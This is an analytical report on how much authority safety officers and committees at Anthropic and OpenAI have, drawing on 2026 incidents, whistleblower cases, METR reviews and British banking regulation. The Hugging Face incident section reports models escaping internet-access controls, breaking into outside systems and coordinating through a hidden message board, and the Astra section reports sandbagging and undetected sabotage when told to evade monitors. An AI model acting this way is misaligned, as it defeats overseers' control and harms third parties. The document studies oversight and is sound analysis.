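Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a safety officer has changed a decision. Suppose an officer has doubts about three launches in one year. The first team hears about the doubts early and never asks for approval. The second adds a safeguard and gets approval. The third launches six weeks late, after what the company calls further testing. At another company, the officer approves everything without reading it, but one project fails for technical reasons, a large customer insists on a safeguard for the second, and a chip shortage delays the third by six weeks. The public would see the same outcomes at both companies and no refusal at either.

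Therefore, neither a lack of refusals nor a delay is strong evidence of how much power an officer has. Companies also choose what to publish, and they have reason to announce a cautious decision, which makes good publicity, but not an overruled objection, which could end up in a lawsuit. Testimony, leaks and other evidence that a company did not volunteer usually deserve more weight than an announcement.

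### Microsoft's test in India

In the earliest case, Microsoft reportedly bypassed the joint deployment safety board it had with OpenAI in 2022, which was supposed to approve new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4 but later confirmed that it had.

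The board had formal power over this kind of decision, and there is no sign that it used that power. Microsoft's staff may have ignored the board, or they may not have realised that a small trial needed its approval. Either way, the board found out from the model's behaviour, when the public was already using it. Outsiders found out more than a year later, from someone who had left OpenAI.

### Anthropic's late and incomplete tests

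In October 2024, Anthropic voluntarily published the lapses it had found. Sam McCandlish was the Responsible Scaling Officer for most of the period they covered. Besides the late tests, the missing techniques and the unproven safety margin, Anthropic reported that staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of whether models could work autonomously, though an ambiguous clause might have required a change to the policy first.

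The missing techniques were basic. "Best-of-N" means giving a model several tries at a task and counting the best, and chain-of-thought prompting means asking it to reason in steps before answering. A test without them can make a dangerous model look safe, because a determined user would try both. Anthropic thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low, and an internal report for decision-makers had disclosed the gaps.

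Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It had a fair argument for the change, even though the change looks convenient. Staff had used the three extra days to improve the tests, and a rushed test can be worse than a late one. To address the missing techniques, the company began tracking gaps systematically.

This is decent evidence that someone at Anthropic was checking compliance and that the company would publish minor failures. It shows little about the officer, because Anthropic did not say who discovered the lapses, whether McCandlish had accepted the delay in advance, or when the board learned of them. Anthropic also judged for itself how serious its mistakes were.

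### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which require stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model had needed. Anthropic adopted them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not concluded that the model did.

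The policy then in force gave the final decision to the chief executive and the RSO, by then Jared Kaplan. Kaplan himself explained the decision to TIME, saying in effect that the company preferred to err on the side of caution when unsure. Officers are easier to hold accountable when they publicly explain their decisions than when their company only announces the result.

The decision changed how Anthropic released the model but did not stop the release. The company had been preparing the protections since at least October 2024, when it described plans for software to screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new ways around the safeguards. By May, the officer could require protections that already existed. Refusing to launch until staff had built them would have been a harder test of his authority.

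Anthropic had also relaxed the security half of the standard eight days earlier, on May 14. The standard had required Anthropic to protect its models against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. The amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. This narrowed the requirement just before Anthropic had to meet it, though Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps no company could have stopped a skilled employee from stealing a model. The RSO helps propose such changes, but there is no public record of whether Kaplan supported this one, or whether Anthropic could have met the old standard in time.

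### A threshold Anthropic could hardly rule out

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If it had decided otherwise, it would have had to write what it called an affirmative case, identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

The chief executive and the RSO again had the final say, but the announcement refers only to "our determination". Because the question had become so hard to answer, Anthropic had promised when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its decision about the threshold.

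Anthropic therefore did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, while deciding that the model had not crossed it. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how the company classifies it. It also let the company avoid declaring that it had reached a threshold that carried further duties. Outsiders would need to know whether Kaplan, or anyone else involved, thought they couldn't tell if the model had crossed the threshold, and whether the policy allowed the company to treat that uncertainty as a crossing, as it had in May 2025.

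### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos models are the best evidence that safety concerns have changed one of its launches. In April 2026 it judged Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, too dangerous for general release. It gave access first to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, then to about 40 more organisations, and in June to 150 in more than 15 countries. The partners were meant to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers could exploit them.

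A safer version became available in June. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as calling that release "deliberately more conservative". Her comment makes it likely that caution shaped the product and not just its publicity.

Since the RSO must approve relevant deployment decisions, Kaplan presumably approved these. There is no public sign of a dispute. If Amodei, Kaplan and the product staff all wanted to restrict Mythos, the decision shows that Anthropic's leaders can be cautious, but not that the RSO could have made them cautious. Members of an online group also got around the restriction by guessing the model's web address from the company's naming habits and using a contractor's access.

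### What meeting the threshold triggered

Anthropic said in its November 10, 2026 investor filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. This did not trigger an automatic pause. The policy's duties apply to models that have crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that none of those duties had been triggered yet.

The policy did not require the pause in new releases that Amodei announced that month, so the pause should not be credited to the threshold. He also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that it would stop building AI if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which he does not believe now.

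The pause may well be Anthropic's most expensive safety decision, but it is poor evidence of the RSO's power because the chief executive wanted it.

### The two delays at OpenAI

The SSC has a longer public record than Anthropic's officer. In September 2024, OpenAI disclosed that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI didn't say whether either had asked for changes.

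Kolter's May 2026 testimony that two releases were delayed without pushback goes much further. He was under oath and describing events he had taken part in, so his account is better evidence than a press release. But he had a reason to present his committee as effective, and it is not publicly known which releases he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed as a result.

Those details would help show how much power the committee has. A two-day delay to let the committee finish reading would show that it can insist on its procedure. A two-month delay to rebuild a safeguard, with a competitor's launch approaching, would show real power over the company. If management has not pushed back, that could mean it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

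### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident tested whether warnings inside OpenAI reached someone who could act on them. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls on their internet access and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and other outside systems. Models working on separate tasks shared discoveries through an improvised message board hidden in a system OpenAI used to install software.

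| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff open a security incident, close the known routes and later restart the tests |
| July 9–13 | The models break into outside systems; OpenAI does not yet know |
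| July 19–20 | A new alert leads staff to start stopping the tests and to connect the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part and says it is regularly briefing the SSC |
| July 28 | OpenAI says it will take its findings to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) when its review is complete |

The SSC therefore knew by July 21, about eight weeks after the first team noticed something wrong. OpenAI (2026) said that its investigation had the committee's oversight and that it was briefing the committee on new controls and their effects. There is no public record of when Kolter first heard, or of any order from the SSC or the SAG, although the SSC may well have given instructions privately.

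The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This is very close to the example of the unfinished biology test, in which the people who know about a gap assume that others will weigh it. The June 27 decision is worse in one respect, because the responders knew the main fact and let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network.

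*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. If this is accurate, executives who could have slowed the tests chose to keep to the schedule. It is unclear from the published passage whether the emails or the executives' reply reached the SSC or the SAG.

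The SSC's power to halt releases was of little use here because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee could have used its broader power to require safeguards, but only if someone had told it that the tests were unsafe. The SAG had a similar problem, since its main job is to review reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, but the danger came from the testing itself.

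How OpenAI first classified the incident may also have affected who heard about it. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially saw the incident primarily as a security issue and later understood that models were using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Engineers who find a security hole close it and reopen the service, which is roughly what happened in early July, but they have good reason to keep the tests shut if they believe the model itself is looking for holes.

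Outsiders still know little about the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the May sighting, the June alert and the July 5 response, the events that matter most for judging who had authority. OpenAI's own technical report covers a longer period, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The people best placed to explain that reasoning may not be free to do so. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes how OpenAI fired safety staff involved in the investigation, and how by October three former employees were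 publicly disputing its account of why.

### Who can stop a test now

OpenAI's most useful change after the incident was to page on-call safety, security and research staff for the most severe alerts, and to expect them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

The new rule requires someone to justify continuing a test, whereas before someone had to justify stopping it. If the system had classed the June 27 alert as severe, the rule would probably have required the staff who answered it to pause the evaluation, because they had already found that the activity was real. An engineer who pauses a test can also defend the decision to an impatient colleague more easily by citing the rule than by citing a hunch.

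OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It has not said publicly who has those powers. The restart rule matters as much as the stop rule because in July staff resumed the tests before anyone understood the problem.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, so the company has done more than rewrite a policy. OpenAI believes that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after improving its monitors with hindsight, so the estimate is probably a little generous.

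### Pausing and releasing Astra

OpenAI's decisions about its model Astra are the clearest case of a written rule affecting development. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was roughly what OpenAI had promised, since its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

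OpenAI also paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety, which makes it a bigger step than the release delays Kolter described. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after that incident to strengthen its systems. Both statements can be true, since a pause can have several causes, but they make it hard to tell how much the Critical threshold contributed.

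It is also unclear who made the decisions. In its announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1, OpenAI did not attribute them to the SAG, the chief executive or the SSC. According to the Financial Times, the Preparedness team ended about a week before the first announcement, so the staff responsible for assessing the model may also have been changing at the time.

OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement, and cited results from two kinds of tests. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests, which OpenAI built, gave the models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of them, and Astra never did.

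About one in 12 hacking requests still got through in the first set of tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Someone had to decide that better behaviour outweighed weaker monitoring, and no test result could settle that. A named officer would be valuable here because outsiders could ask why that person accepted the trade-off.

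OpenAI probably had commercial reasons both for and against holding Astra back. A delay costs sales, but OpenAI was also courting customers who would use its models to prevent cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company saw this business as a critical revenue stream. Restricting Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a few partners limited misuse and also advertised how powerful those abilities were. The restriction may have been sincere, but an outsider can't treat it as proof that the safety staff prevailed over the sales staff.

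### A delay with a named explanation

On September 28, OpenAI said it was delaying its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns its researchers had raised. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

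Of OpenAI's public decisions in 2026, this one comes closest to showing how an objection leads to a delay. Staff raised a problem similar to the persistence that had led the models to attack Hugging Face, and the executive responsible for safety defended the delay under her own name. If the account is complete, the company handled staff concerns better than it had in the spring, when executives reportedly told worried employees to keep to the schedule.

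It is unclear whether Jain made the decision or only explained it. The SAG may have recommended the delay, the SSC may have insisted on it, or Altman may have decided without either. The delay may have been entirely about safety, but announcing it on September 28 also helped OpenAI. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and the New York Times report on the ignored warnings appeared that day as well.

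### Models that may never come up for release

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

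Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither reply was a denial. But "many employees" could mean 30 people or 3,000, and staff worries are not a formal objection from the RSO or the SSC. The report is stronger evidence that employees saw a problem than that anyone with authority had acted on it.

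In its reply, Anthropic identifies the main difficulty with relying on powers over release. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so from inside OpenAI. If a company keeps its most dangerous model in-house, a committee that can halt releases has no release to halt, and must ask for safeguards on research it may know little about. Anthropic's officer is formally in a better position because his approval also covers decisions about development.

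Outsiders can also use the 30-day deadline in Anthropic's policy for analysing a riskier internal model as a check. If Axios's sources are right and no analysis appears, either Anthropic has not found the model significantly riskier or it has missed the deadline. The RSO interprets the policy, so he should be able to say which.

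## Can staff and outside reviewers challenge the people in charge?

Staff and outside reviewers can criticise but not block a safety decision at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's employees can report a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer, and California law protects safety staff who take certain warnings to their superiors or the government. Outside reviewers have found serious faults in Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the company has redrafted some of its text. There is no public sign that a staff report or an outside review has held back a model.

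### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic gave staff its current policy on reporting breaches of the RSP, and it published the policy on March 24. The new version added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break the rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets minimum terms for staff reports of possible breaches. Staff may report anonymously or under their own names and can choose who receives the report. The choices must include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including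 those the company rejected. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

The choice of recipient is useful because the officer approves many of the decisions that staff might complain about. An evaluator who thinks Jared Kaplan approved a launch based on an unfinished test should not have to complain to Kaplan. But the alternative may not be very independent, because the RSP does not specify which director hears a complaint about the officer, and two of the directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the company with him. The RSP also does not guarantee a board recipient for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision with the officer. Anthropic could fix both problems by sending complaints about either man to the two directors on the safety and risk committee.

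The process also covers only breaches of the RSP, and version 3 has fewer firm rules to breach. If the two executives follow every step but accept a weak argument, an employee who spots the weakness has no breach to report. The employee can still object in the internal feedback on the Risk Report, which the board receives along with the decision. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, analyzed what appears to be an earlier version of the policy. It noted that Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under separate policies that the company had not published. AIWI saw it as a positive that research partners and evaluators could apparently use the channel too.

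Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance, because employees can only object to what they can see. Those who read the full report can tell whether the public version leaves out something important. But each of them may leave a widely known problem for the others to raise, and an anonymous channel doesn't remove that temptation.

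### What SB 53 protects

Anthropic's process is a company promise, but California's SB 53 gives some employees legal rights. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a dangerous loss of control over a model. A frontier developer may not silence or punish these employees for disclosing that it has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk as defined in the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe so.

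The law protects disclosures only if they go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover an employee who takes the warning to a journalist or an outside research group.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy, since a chief executive accused in a report under SB 53 would not receive the quarterly update about it.

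An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer, like any employee, when reporting a suspected violation of law to the government or within the company. SB 53 mainly adds protection for warning about a danger that may break no law, which is important because few laws apply to AI development. It would make sense to extend this protection to all technical staff, since the first person to notice a model behaving strangely may not work on safety.

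If a company dismisses a covered employee after a protected report, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is a demanding standard for the company, but by the time of a lawsuit the employee has already lost the job.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company said an internal investigation had found that they went outside established procedures, and it described a pattern of misconduct. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential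 material with an outside AI safety organisation.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni was also involved. Wang had helped lead the programme that wrote safety cases. They gave their side in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council because they considered these bodies responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI.

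Each of the three gave a different explanation. Korbak said he had tried to follow the rules on dealing with outsiders while OpenAI was still writing them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that OpenAI did not remove the access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident. All three denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press.

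These accounts are compatible with much of what OpenAI said. A researcher can follow the team's customs in good faith and still break a written policy. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing the policy at the time and what the three shared, and OpenAI has published neither. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked like the company was firing whistleblowers, which went further than the evidence. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could frighten other staff, because employees who don't know what is forbidden will also avoid things that are allowed.

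The law probably would not have protected the three. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says that he knows of no law that covers disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and that in his opinion none should. There is a reasonable case for that view, because a company can't keep secrets if each employee may decide which outsiders to trust. The attorney general is a safer recipient, and that same week he sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. But he is a poor substitute for an outside safety organisation when a researcher wants a technical opinion on whether a test is sound.

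Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to stop developments that make models harder to monitor, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts under clear rules. They did not ask for their jobs back. It is unclear whether any of the three bodies replied.

The SSC has good reason to care about the dismissals, whether or not it thinks they were justified, because its part-time members depend on researchers willing to report bad news. The committee could insist on a written rule about what employees may tell approved evaluators, without taking a side in the dispute. The need for such a rule dates back to at least April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers.

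### Grades based on public documents

Outsiders without access to a company can still grade what it publishes. In a SaferAI study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel considers a wider range of evidence, and the governance part of the institute's 2025 index covered legal structure and whistleblowing policies.

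These grades are useful for identifying commitments a company hasn't made. If its policies include no reporting channel, the company can't easily claim to have been misunderstood, and a low score gives it a list of things to fix. The grades are much less useful for judging whether a commitment works in practice. OpenAI could score well for publishing an excellent whistleblowing policy while its researchers were afraid to speak.

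A public document can also make a risk look smaller than the private version does. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two, the figure in its threshold for automated research. A grader who saw only the public version might have credited Anthropic for a clear statement without knowing how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

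### Who reviews a Risk Report, and when?

Outside reviewers can see the private version of a report. Anthropic has to get a review only if a report on a model past the automated-research threshold is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) requests one. Neither condition is known to have applied to the reviews METR published in 2026, so Anthropic seems to have commissioned them voluntarily.

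Anthropic selects the reviewer, after consulting the board and with the trust's approval. The people who do the work may not have a financial interest in the company or be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether its redactions are reasonable. They also identify where they disagree with the report and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

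Anthropic also promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in the RSP. This review does not judge whether the company was right. The reviewer would check whether the chief executive and the RSO approved the February 2026 Risk Report, whether the board received it, and whether it came out on time. If so, the report would pass, even though METR found that part of it did not support its own conclusion.

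The procedural check is still useful, because a reviewer can easily prove that an approval was late or missing, and the company would struggle to excuse it. Anthropic has promised these checks since version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, so it should have commissioned at least one by now. It is unclear whether it has published a result, and the policy does not require it to. Anthropic found the compliance lapses it disclosed in 2024 through its own review. Publishing even a two-page summary each year would let outsiders confirm that the checks take place.

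### What METR found

METR reviewed four pieces of Anthropic's risk reporting in 2026. The first was a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and reviewed two versions, dated February 11 and March 3. It expected Anthropic to change the public text to resemble the March 3 version. The table covers the other three.

| Published | Section of the Risk Report | What METR could see | Did it agree that the risk was low? | Main objection |
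|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Yes, but because of evidence from outside the report | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| October 20 | Misalignment, August report | Only the internal report | Yes, as a best guess | The case could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 5 | Automated research, August report | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Yes | The models may already have crossed the threshold |

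METR's May review shows that a company can reach a reasonable conclusion with a poor argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

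If the chief executive and the RSO approved the February report in the usual way, they accepted an argument that outside specialists then rejected. The mistake seems to have done no harm, because the model was not capable enough to cause any. The same mistake about a more capable model could be disastrous, and there might be no later evidence to correct it.

The October review had the least access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited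 abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

This agreement is worrying because a company that is safe because its models are weak becomes less safe each time they improve. An officer would have to read the reasons, not just the reassuring verdict, to see the need for better monitoring before the next model.

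### The dispute over a factor of two

In November, METR published its most thorough work, a study of the pace of research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about 15 interviews with staff and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

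Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two, and if AI could plausibly account for much of the increase. In the policy's example, models' effective computing power normally grows ninefold each year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9).

Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

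Nobody can tell for certain from numbers like these whether the rate has doubled, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Working from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because when an estimate is that close to a threshold with serious duties attached, calling it "less than two" is convenient for the company. The officer who interprets the policy should have insisted on the plainer wording.

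Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason if one believes the race is dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

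### Did Anthropic change course?

The reviews have changed documents more clearly than decisions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions of both the sabotage report and the February Risk Report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took the expected changes into account and still reached the same verdict.

The November reviews may have had a larger effect. Five days after METR published them, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, and it announced a pause in new general releases the same month. The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic had its own data throughout, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. METR's findings probably made it harder for the company to keep denying that it had reached the threshold, but there is no evidence that they caused the pause.

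### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei made Anthropic's promise in an essay, and on September 12 Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to OpenAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, also pledges companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

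Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that a METR team had begun to receive such access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

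The new terms are better than those of the October review. Anthropic gave up its right to veto publication, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The assessment published in November began before these terms were announced, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public from it, so it did not test the new terms.

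Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. An employee can therefore take a technical concern to an outside expert with the company's approval. Korbak and colleagues wanted OpenAI to make clear that its staff may do the same. The METR team could also warn Anthropic's board or the trust about a weak assessment before a launch, if Anthropic let the team report to them directly.

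It is unclear how far OpenAI has got with its own promise. After the Hugging Face incident, it gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access, compared with METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end or limit its work with METR. A company can end the access of an evaluator it has invited in, so evaluators have some reason to avoid upsetting the company. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would largely remove that pressure if the law also stopped companies from dismissing evaluators over unwelcome findings.

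## Does naming a responsible person work in other industries?

Naming a responsible person seems to help in banking and medicine, but the people named there have outside support that AI safety officers mostly lack. In Britain, nearly all the bank and insurance managers who answered a regulator's survey said behaviour had improved since the law made named managers responsible for specific duties. American banks with powerful risk officers came through the 2008 financial crisis in better shape than others, though those banks may have been more cautious anyway. The clearest example of one person's veto is in the EU, where a batch of medicine can't be sold until a qualified expert has certified it.

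### How Britain ties managers to duties

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, an example of the problem of many hands. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016. Two regulators run it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave.

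The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the regime works. Each of a firm's most senior decision-makers holds a defined function, such as finance or operations. The firm must also divide prescribed responsibilities, including whistleblowing and outsourcing, among them. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm draws up a map of how the roles fit together. The regime also covers some part-time directors, such as the chair of a board's risk committee. A similar rule for AI would therefore apply to Zico Kolter at OpenAI as well as to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

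Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules, and to supervise any work they delegate. They aren't automatically punished for every failure in their area. An earlier version of the law would have presumed them at fault unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped that presumption before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove its case.

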